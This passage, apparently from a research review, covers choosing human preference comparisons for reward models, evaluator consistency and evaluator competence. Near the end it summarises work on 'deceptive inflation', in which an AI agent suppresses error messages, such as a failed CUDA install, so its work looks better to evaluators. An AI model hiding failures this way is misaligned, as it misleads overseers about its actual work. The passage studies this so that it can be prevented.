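Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human choices already recorded in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They trained only the final layer of a reward model, in batches of 50 comparisons, and averaged the results of 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers. Their rule again did best, though some of the differences could have been due to chance,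 and other reward models judged the answers.

Favoring near-ties can backfire. In a test with simulated labels, 40 of 100 pairs were near-ties that differed mostly along the same direction in feature space. Uncertainty sampling, which favors near-ties, used most of its comparisons on those 40 and learned little about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than the other methods, including random selection.

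The largest reported reduction in comparisons, at least five-sixths, comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a rule picked two of them, and a large language model judged which was better, so all the labels were simulated. Two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for pairs with a large difference in quality. DRTS draws two sets of plausible rewards and pairs the best answer under one with the worst answer under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Policies trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones.

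The gains over the starting model, in points out of 100 after training on the full datasets, were as follows.

| How the pairs were chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Large model's answer assumed better than small model's | +13.7 | +10.0 |

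These results go against the preference for near-ties. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that pairs with large gaps give a clearer training signal, whereas double Thompson sampling often compares two strong answers. Pairs with large gaps also tend to differ in more features, which can outweigh their lower p(1 − p).

The reduction in comparisons is less relevant to scarce expertise than it first appears, because it applies to training the policy. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full original dataset, and random selection worked well for them. The method in the last row of the table produced the best policy without any judgements, by assuming that a 32-billion-parameter model always gives a better answer than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from pairing good answers with bad ones, which a developer can sometimes do without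 an evaluator. This is unlikely to work when a specialist has to decide which of two capable models made a subtle mistake.

The best rule can also depend on the budget. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated evaluators comparing 100 items with known true values and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with those values. Their Swiss InfoGain method runs a tournament in rounds and pairs items whose current ratings make p(1 − p) large. It did best across low and medium budgets, using fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Above about 15,000 comparisons, comparing every item with every other and counting wins worked better. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain.

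100 items make 4,950 possible pairs, so 15,000 comparisons means judging each pair about three times. A developer with few experts will collect far fewer comparisons than that, and in that range active selection did better in the simulation. But the simulation scored each item separately, so it does not show how much active selection adds when a reward model already uses what it learns about one output to score others.

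### Tests in which random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection offered little or no benefit in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new answers for comparison as it trains. The experiments used prompts from two standard datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The human choices recorded in those datasets could not supply the labels because the answers were new. The paper's explanation is that a selection rule can add little because the policy already produces a rich set of answers and pretrained models already know a lot. It tested only one strategy, which picked uncertain prompts and then filtered pairs by their reward gap. DRTS and DeltaUCB might have done better, although they would have had fewer bad answers to choose from than in a pool written by 30 models.

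Zhou and Biyik's results are more relevant because they tested the same methods on both simulated and human labels. They trained reward models for 12 simulated control tasks, such as robot walking, starting with 8 comparisons and adding 60 more from a pool of 150,000. They chose comparisons either at random or by information gain, using five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. With simulated evaluators who made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15 percent of pairs, information gain was significantly better than random selection, in the statistical sense, for three of the five, which did not include their own method.

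Zhou and Biyik then used preferences collected from a crowd of people. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the human choices well. They suggest that the people in the crowd wanted different things, which a single reward model could not represent. Other differences between people and simulated evaluators, such as fatigue or mistakes on hard pairs, could also explain the result. The experiment also used five runs per task instead of twelve, so it could have missed a small benefit of active selection.

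Together with Zhao and Jun's result, this makes the evidence on human labels mixed. Choosing which comparisons to ask for helped with one set of recorded human choices about text but failed with another about robot movements, and neither test involved scarce experts. Random choice has also been competitive when researchers selected expert reviews to train a proxy grader, a model that grades in the expert's place.

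### Why gains in simulation may not carry over

Simulated evaluators usually follow the same formula that the selection rule assumes. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation draws wins and losses from a Bradley–Terry curve, with some ties added, and the rule uses the same curve to identify informative pairs. In this setup, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the estimates converge, but not the values they converge to. If real people's preferences do not fit a single scale, a rule that concentrates on near-ties makes the reward model fit those pairs more closely, possibly at the expense of more typical ones.

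Disagreement between people can also look like uncertainty that more labels would remove. If half the evaluators firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the predicted probability that A is preferred stays near 50 percent however many of them vote, so uncertainty sampling keeps choosing that pair. Information gain should handle this better, since it is low when the reward models all predict 50 percent. But it depends on a good estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which is hard to get from a few dozen labels.

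*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) simulated groups of trainers who varied in reliability and marked an agent's actions as right or wrong. Asking about the most uncertain actions sped up learning in most of the tasks. However, the method gives each trainer a single reliability for all questions. People make more mistakes on harder questions, which a rule based on uncertainty may select more often.

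Harder questions also take longer to judge, while simulations treat every label as taking the same time. An evenly matched pair gives about 5.3 times as much information about the gap between its two items as a pair with 95 percent agreement. But if a specialist can judge the lopsided pair in twenty minutes and needs two hours for the close one, the close pair gives less information per hour. Compared with a pair with 70 percent agreement, the close pair loses its advantage if it takes about 20 percent longer.

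Slow labels also limit how often the choice of comparisons can be adjusted. In the running example, 200 comparisons in batches of 50 make four rounds. The first batch has to be chosen with almost no information about what evaluators prefer, so their answers can guide the choice of only the other three. Smaller batches would allow more rounds, but specialists working in parallel would have to wait for one another.

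Even if selection produces a more accurate reward model, the policy may not improve. Zhao and Jun leave open whether it does. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, policies trained on reward models from all five methods ended up performing about equally well, although the reward models differed in accuracy.

With only 200 comparisons, a developer can get some of the benefit of careful selection by removing near-duplicates and obvious mismatches, then choosing at random from the rest. More elaborate selection makes most sense if a trial on similar human labels has already shown a gain. With either method, some comparisons should come from a purely random sample of outputs, because the reward model's accuracy on pairs chosen for being difficult or informative doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary work. Setting aside 50 comparisons for this test would leave 150 for training. If the reward model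 agreed with the specialists on 70 percent of the 50, the standard error of that figure would still be about 6.5 percentage points.

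## Consistency: does the same evaluator give the same answer twice?

Training a reward model assumes that each evaluator has a stable preference. A developer can test this by asking the same evaluator the same question twice, but every repeat uses a judgement that could have gone to a new output.

### Four kinds of consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four kinds of consistency. Temporal consistency means giving the same answer to the same question at different times. Framing consistency means giving the same answer when only the wording changes. Order consistency means preferring the same output whether it appears first or second. Cross-item consistency means taking a coherent position on different items that involve the same value, such as several prompts about privacy.

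For the first three, the usual measure is the share of repeated questions on which an evaluator's two answers match. Exact matches are rare on a 100-point scale, so two ratings can count as matching if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between an evaluator's ratings of related items.

Order effects in people can be small. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, in random positions, and then ranked them. If position had no effect, the model in each position would be ranked best 25 percent of the time. The model in the last position was ranked best 28.6 percent of the time, and those in the other positions 23 to 24 percent each. When GPT-4o simulated the participants, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 percent of the time.

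How a question is asked can matter more. The same participants also rated each model from 0 to 100, and their ratings and rankings agreed on the best model only 68.8 percent of the time. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced annotators scored 650 items under reworded versions of the same instructions, and the scores matched 78 percent of the time. At least three people rated each item, so differences between people may explain some of the mismatch.

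### Slips, missing opinions and opinions formed on the spot

An evaluator with a settled view can still misread an answer or click the wrong button. This is random error, and if it favours neither side, repeating the question enough times will reveal the settled view.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and asking them more often won't reveal a view they don't have. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.

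A constructed preference is an opinion that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. When a chatbot gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one evaluator scored the reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depends on which the evaluator noticed. Collecting more answers will give a steadier average, but that average still depends on how the developer asks the question.

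The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish these cases. If an evaluator picks A three times out of four, the model infers a reward gap of about 1.1, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as a reasonable way to record a weak preference. But an evaluator who has no opinion and guesses will pick A half the time, so the model will infer that A and B are equally good.

### Inconsistency in two preference datasets

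Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful).

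Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-duplicates. They used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured the similarity between lists on a scale where 1 means identical. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences.

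By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. Some of the differences in both datasets may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. The 673 PluriHarms judgements cover only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, about 29 percent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7 percent by more than 30.

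Only 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases had the same prompt, reply and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as not reading the reply, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. In one case, the message was "Hello", the reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person rated that reply 10, 50 and 100.

Those three scores may have an explanation other than a missing opinion, though it is hard to imagine a preference that would produce them. PRISM participants rated up to four replies side by side, so a plain greeting could have looked good next to poor replies and dull next to better ones. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledged that slider ratings add some noise to each person's scores. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because their scores differed, so we can't use them to estimate how often people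 score exact repeats inconsistently. Classifying the cases also required judgement. The researchers counted all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about such exchanges.

The largest effect of wording came from two PluriHarms prompts asking how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously by manipulating its boron controls. The first mentioned ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average rating also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording affected the group as a whole, and adding evaluators would not have removed the difference.

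Asking many people did help with another pair, about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. Twenty-two percent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, and one person gave scores of 93 and 12. But these differences went in both directions, so the averages were close, at 48.2 and 49.3.

### Inconsistent evaluators were more lenient

In PluriHarms, the less consistent evaluators judged prompts to be less harmful. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have had similar averages. In simulations with five evaluators per prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer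 who filters evaluators for consistency may therefore unintentionally make the safety standard stricter.

This result uses a different measure of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the spread of a person's scores within one harm theme by the spread of the same person's scores on random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme could therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who rates nearly everything in the theme close to 100 would count as consistent. The lenient evaluators may not have been careless, and the data do not show which half was right.

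The 18.6 percent figure may also overstate the effect of filtering. The detailed results list 17 prompts that flipped when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 that flipped when only the less consistent half did. The two groups total 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7 percent, but the first group alone is 11.3 percent. Li and colleagues also deliberately included many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip more easily.

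Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographics, politics or psychological traits. A developer would have to measure consistency directly.

### Objections to these findings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many judgements won't remove every inconsistency because some are systematic, and the reactor prompts support this claim. They accept that a statistical model can give each evaluator and each item its own error rate, but argue that a missing opinion calls for discarding the answer and a constructed preference calls for a better question. They add that standard noise models cope badly with errors that lean towards leniency. A model could include a leniency term for each evaluator, but estimating it takes more labels per person than a developer with few evaluators is likely to have.

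Inattention probably also explains some of the inconsistencies, including the few cases in which people gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt. It is unlikely to explain all of them because, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, they persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and type of content.

Others may object that consistency checks cost too much, but Ghafouri and colleagues answer that even a small set of repeats is informative. To the objection that human preferences will matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, they reply that safety training still relies on human judgement. They concede that the effect on trained models might be negligible, and they did not test whether filtering or reweighting evaluators produces a better reward model.

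### What happens when people judge the same pair again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) directly tests whether people's preferences stay consistent over time. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent).

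Suppose an evaluator has a usual view of each pair and departs from it with probability e, independently each time and equally often in both directions. Two answers match if both follow the usual view or both depart from it, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

which gives e = 0.2. Each answer departs from the person's usual view 20 percent of the time.

| Strength of first preference | Same answer preferred again | Implied departures from usual view |
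|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 20% |

With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 57 and 79 percent, which puts e between about 12 and 31 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from just ten people. Participants could also choose "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals.

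Non-attitudes could produce the same 68 percent. If people had firm views on 36 percent of the pairs and guessed on the rest, their two answers would match on all of the first group and half of the second, which adds up to 68 percent. Asking a third time would not distinguish the two explanations, since both predict three identical answers on 52 percent of pairs. Asking four times would give identical answers on 44 percent of pairs under non-attitudes and 41 percent under the other explanation, a difference that would take a great many repeats to detect. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as the strength of the preference or the effect of changing the wording.

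A reward model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's accuracy of 72.8 percent on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9 percent retest rate. But a model that always predicted each person's usual view would match a new answer about 85 percent of the time, because only the person's answer would vary.

Evaluators give more consistent answers on other tasks. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the sections of 50 research papers twice, and the rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.95, although a model can be consistent because it repeats the same mistakes. People's general opinions can also be more stable than their individual judgements suggest. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour that the participants had written two years earlier,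 and 92 percent said the descriptions still reflected their preferences.

Reasoning ability may affect consistency too. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues gave ten people a 20-question reasoning test, then asked them to judge whether GPT-4 had answered 25 other reasoning questions correctly. When they repeated the task, high scorers gave the same judgement 92 percent of the time and low scorers 45 percent.

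Ten people are too few to support a screening policy, and the paper does not report the group sizes or the time between rounds. The 45 percent figure is also odd, because someone who guessed right or wrong at random would repeat their answer half the time, and independent errors cannot push the expected rate lower. The low scorers may have been guessing and fallen below 50 percent by chance. Since the screening test and the task both used reasoning questions, the result may not carry over to judging essays or medical advice.

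### What changes when evaluators are scarce

A developer with plenty of evaluators can reduce random error by taking a majority vote. If the evaluators share a usual view and each departs from it 20 percent of the time, a majority of three departs from it about 10 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 6 percent. In the running example, with five votes per pair, 200 comparisons would cover only 40 pairs. If the specialists instead judge 200 pairs once each, about 40 of the labels will go against their usual views.

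A reward model can average out some labeling errors across pairs, but it needs more data. A 20 percent error rate shrinks the average signal in each label to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its size. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many. At that error rate, 200 comparisons are about as useful as 72 without such errors.

A small group's habits can also end up in the data. Ninety people gave the two app prompts almost the same average rating. If the only evaluator had been the person who gave 93 and 12, the reward model would have learned that one wording was far more harmful than the other. With no other ratings to compare, nothing in the data would have suggested a mistake.

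Discarding doubtful labels is also harder. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences for training and testing, leaving 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one answer. A developer who started with 200 such comparisons and lost the same share would have about 86 left.

### The cost of repeat questions

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, the repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each.

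This advice does not work with 200 comparisons. Repeating 5 to 8 percent of them gives 10 to 16 repeats, too few to assess even one specialist. If ten specialists made 20 comparisons each, 15 repeats per person would take up three-quarters of the comparisons. Each repeat takes two hours and costs $340 at the $170 an hour advertised for physicists.

Suppose instead that one specialist makes all 200 comparisons and the developer uses 10 percent of them for repeats. The specialist judges 40 pairs, then judges 20 of them again. If the answers match about as often as in the three-day retest, the specialist moves on to 140 new pairs. If they match only about half the time, the developer uses the last 140 comparisons for a clearer question or a different specialist. The table uses an assumed increase in agreement to 68 percent after either change, and counts only the new pairs as training data.

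| | No repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs judged | 200 | 180 |
| Value in error-free comparisons if agreement is 68% | 72 | 65 |
| Value if the first specialist is guessing and the developer notices | 0 | 50 |
| Margin of error on the agreement rate | no estimate | about ±20 points |

By running the repeats, the developer loses the equivalent of 7 error-free comparisons if the specialist is reasonably consistent, and gains the equivalent of 50 if the specialist is guessing. If the repeats always revealed guessing, they would be worthwhile whenever the probability of guessing was above one in eight. But 20 repeats are not that reliable. If the developer changes course when fewer than 12 match, the test will miss a guessing specialist 25 percent of the time and wrongly reject a specialist with 68 percent agreement about 16 percent of the time. These errors raise the break-even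 probability to about one in five. The developer may reasonably skip the repeats when an experienced specialist is judging a familiar type of question, but they are easier to justify for a new question about values or harm.

Repeats also help with training, which offsets some of the effort they take. When two answers match, the chance that they reflect the specialist's usual view is 94 percent, up from 80 percent for a single answer. But a specialist who spent two hours on a pair may remember the verdict, so a high match rate is weaker evidence of consistency than a low one is of inconsistency.

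The 40 initial pairs can come from the 50 random pairs that the developer has set aside for testing the reward model. The repeats then also help the developer interpret the test. Agreeing with the specialist on 70 percent of the test pairs is a poor result if the specialist never changes their mind. But if the specialist departs from their usual view 20 percent of the time, even a perfect model of that view would score only about 80 percent.

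## Competence: can the evaluator see the difference that matters?

Competence is the ability to prefer the better output. Asking an evaluator the same questions again measures only consistency, and an evaluator can give the same answers every time and still be right only 60 percent of the time. Competence is harder to check because the developer needs another way of knowing which output is better.

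### Close differences and hidden differences

Evaluators can split almost evenly between two medical summaries because the summaries present the same facts in a different order, or because one gives a dose ten times too high and few evaluators notice. Xing describes the first pair as hard to compare because the summaries are close, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs a reward gap near zero, so training does little to discourage the policy from giving the wrong dose.

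Xing's model adds two quantities to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds = b + m · d

Here d is the true difference in quality, meaning the difference an evaluator would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier m ≥ 0 measures how much that difference affects the evaluator's choice. The default bias b is a preference for one answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its format or its position on the screen. With m = 1 and b = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

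If the reordered summaries differ by 0.1 and m is 1, the log-odds are 0.1, and 52.5 percent of evaluators pick the better one. If the summaries with different doses differ by 2 but m is only 0.05, the log-odds are again 0.1 and the votes split the same way.

The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which information takes effort to get and people look only as far as seems worthwhile. The multiplier is one divided by the cost of information, so an error that takes an hour to verify has a much lower multiplier than a spelling mistake. Xing presents the formula as motivated by this theory, not strictly derived from it.

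### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

A multiplier that varies between pairs can reverse a ranking even when most evaluators are right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no bias. Evaluators easily see the difference between B and C but largely miss the one between A and C, which is twice as large. The table shows the best Bradley–Terry fit when the developer asks about each pair equally often, using one of the scales Xing considers.

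| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Evaluators preferring the better answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B above A. A's lead over B and B's lead over C add up to 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 in log-odds, but the votes put A only 0.4 ahead of C. The fit therefore raises A's lead over C and shrinks the other two leads, which turns A's small lead over B negative.

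Collecting more votes in the same proportions only makes the wrong ranking more certain. The developer could restore the right order by asking about the pair A and B roughly one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, but can't tell from the fitted rewards that this is necessary.

### What votes cannot separate

If 60 percent of evaluators prefer A to B, the log-odds are about 0.4. Each row of this table explains that result equally well.

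| True difference (A minus B) | Attention multiplier | Default bias towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.3 | 1 |

A is slightly better than B in one explanation, far better in another, and worse in the last row. Xing proves that for any rewards and any multipliers, some set of biases reproduces the votes exactly. Even if the developer could rule out bias, the votes would still fit any ranking that agrees with the majorities, with gaps of any size. A larger reward model or a prior assumption about rewards may favour one explanation, but the votes are not evidence for it over the others.

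Even if the developer knew the multiplier and the bias, it would need many votes when the multiplier is low, because each vote's Fisher information about the true difference is m² · p(1 − p). Halving the multiplier cuts the information from each nearly even vote to about a quarter, so the number of votes needed grows as 1/m². With a true difference of 1, a majority vote needs about 10 votes to be right 95 percent of the time if m is 1, and about 1,100 if m is 0.1. Xing's lower bound implies that when m is 0.1, no method of analysing the votes could reach that accuracy with fewer than about 320. If m is zero, the votes carry no information about quality.

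This affects how a developer should use specialist time. In the running example, the 400 hours could cover 2,000 twelve-minute comparisons instead of 200 two-hour ones. If the quick comparisons had a fifth of the multiplier, they would provide only as much information about a subtle difference as 80 of the slow ones. Switching to quick comparisons provides more information only if the multiplier stays above about 32 percent of its original value, because ten times as many votes offset a drop by a factor of √10.

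### Evidence that attention varies

Uneven attention should leave cycles in the votes, and the Chatbot Arena data contain slightly more cyclic variation than chance would produce. When Xing divided the votes by type of prompt, coding had the largest excess, with 8.1 percent cyclic variation against an average of 4.5 percent from noise alone, though chance could plausibly explain this difference. Creative prompts had a smaller excess and mathematical prompts had none. The coding result fits the attention theory, but the mathematics result fits it less well, since mathematical answers also take effort to check.

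The evidence weakens further when ties count as half a win for each side. Forcing these votes onto one scale also seems to lose little in practice, about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for noise.

Measuring the multiplier directly requires a task in which researchers know the true difference. Xing reanalysed a perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Participants' multipliers ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For small differences, that sixfold range means the weakest participant would have to judge a pair about 36 times as often as the strongest to provide the same information.

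People in this experiment took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing therefore suggests using response times alongside votes. They could help identify true near-ties. It is less clear that they would expose hidden errors, because an evaluator who overlooks a wrong dose may choose as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference.

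### Why near-ties can waste scarce labels

Active selection often favours pairs on which the model expects an even split. Some of those pairs have answers that are close, and some have a difference that evaluators can't see. Suppose two pairs both have a true difference of 2, but the multiplier is 1 for one pair and 0.05 for the other.

| | Visible difference | Hidden difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators preferring the better answer | 88% | 52.5% |
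| Information per vote if the developer assumes m = 1 | 0.105 | 0.249 |
| Actual information per vote about the true difference | 0.105 | 0.0006 |

A rule that assumes full attention rates a vote on the hidden difference as more than twice as informative, when it actually provides about 170 times less information. Xing concludes that active selection can't make up for attention it leaves unchanged.

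Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree doesn't solve this, because the method works only if votes show which model is right. Suppose one model correctly penalizes the wrong dose and another ignores it. If the votes split evenly, they count as evidence for the second model. The pair is then no longer selected, and the developer has paid for labels that trained the reward model to ignore the error.

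A developer can test for hidden differences by choosing a few pairs of answers that split the votes almost evenly, then giving the evaluators more time or telling them which part of each answer to check. If the votes shift clearly towards one answer, the earlier split probably hid a real difference. If they stay even, the answers may be equally good, or the flaw may still be too hard to find. Developers can also try to raise the multiplier with critiques and debate between AI systems.

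Leike's deliberately inserted flaws can also be used to test a specialist directly. If the specialist prefers the original to the damaged version in 18 of 20 comparisons, the true rate is probably between about 70 and 97 percent. If the specialist prefers it in only 11 of 20, they may be guessing, and the developer has reason to stop selecting near-ties whose outcome depends on this kind of flaw. However, the test takes 40 of the 400 hours.

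### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may also judge carefully but from incomplete information. An AI agent can run hundreds of commands while its user sees only a short log or the final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses training with such evaluators. In its model, evaluators form a belief about what happened from what they can see, then compare outputs by how good they expect the hidden events were. Training on these judgements rewards the policy for how good its behaviour looks.

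In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA. It can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, skipping the package is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't learn about the problem. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a log showing no error conceals a failure values that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate of the agent's work by 4.4 but lowers its actual value by 1. Hiding failures makes the work look better unless the evaluator is at least 83 percent sure that a log showing no error conceals one.

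Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with a truly optimal policy, it looks better to evaluators and leads them to overestimate its work by more on average. The definition does not depend on whether the AI system intends to deceive.

Overjustification is the opposite failure, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In another example, an agent installs NumPy, and a successful installation prints nothing. The user doesn't want a long log, but an evaluator who tends to assume that no output means the agent skipped the step will favour an agent that prints one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. Making evaluators more suspicious is therefore not a general solution.

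They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training produces a policy that looks best to evaluators, but looks better than the truly best policy while performing worse. The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observations. Under these conditions, the gap between apparent and true value is larger for the trained policy than for the truly best one. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the trained policy must have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

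The result assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more wouldn't help. It also applies to direct preference optimization. Lang and colleagues generously assume that the evaluators are otherwise rational, and they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the developer knows what evaluators believe, it can interpret their approval as a response to what they thought happened. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré point out that a developer who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping (*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, 2025).

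Earlier work by Lang and colleagues represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real evaluator could supply. Lang and Forré instead use features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or hit the table. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, whose score is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present.

Suppose an evaluator gives a video 10 when the hand seems to grasp the ball without hitting the table, and 4 when it seems to do both. Grasping the ball is then worth 10 and hitting the table −6. The evaluator gives a third video 10, believing that it shows a clean grasp, but the hand missed the ball and hit the table out of view. A developer who knows what the evaluator believed and what happened can correct that score to −6.

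This fails if the camera never shows the table. The evaluator never believes that the hand has hit it, so the scores fit equally well whether hitting the table is worth −6 or +6. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity. It consists of the changes to the feature values that would alter the true value of some possible behaviour without changing any of the evaluator's scores. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur can be produced by adding and subtracting the combinations that the evaluator believes in across everything shown.

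In the NumPy installation example, the feedback and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs are enough to recover the true values. They are not enough in the CUDA example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback gives only an average value for the two cases. The agent can then still have an incentive to hide errors, even with a perfect belief model.

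Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these examples with simulated evaluators. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that took the evaluators' beliefs into account found it in three versions. In one of those three it succeeded by luck, because the feedback did not determine the answer. They proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

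Nobody has a complete list of the features that real evaluators use. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if its features translate linearly into the evaluator's features in a way that matches the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tried it. The developer would also need to know which features are really present. For a mathematical proof, this means knowing whether the proof is correct, which the evaluator may be unable to tell.

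### Beliefs about what the AI system can do

Evaluators can see everything in a clip and still misjudge what will happen when the policy learns from it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. If the car drives perfectly in the clip, the cliff road looks better. But a car that learns to take the cliff road may drive it imperfectly and go over the edge, so an evaluator who knows the car's limits should prefer the longer road.

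In a simplified setting, a wrong belief provably reduces expected reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest error in the evaluator's estimate of an action's value to the trained agent, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ.

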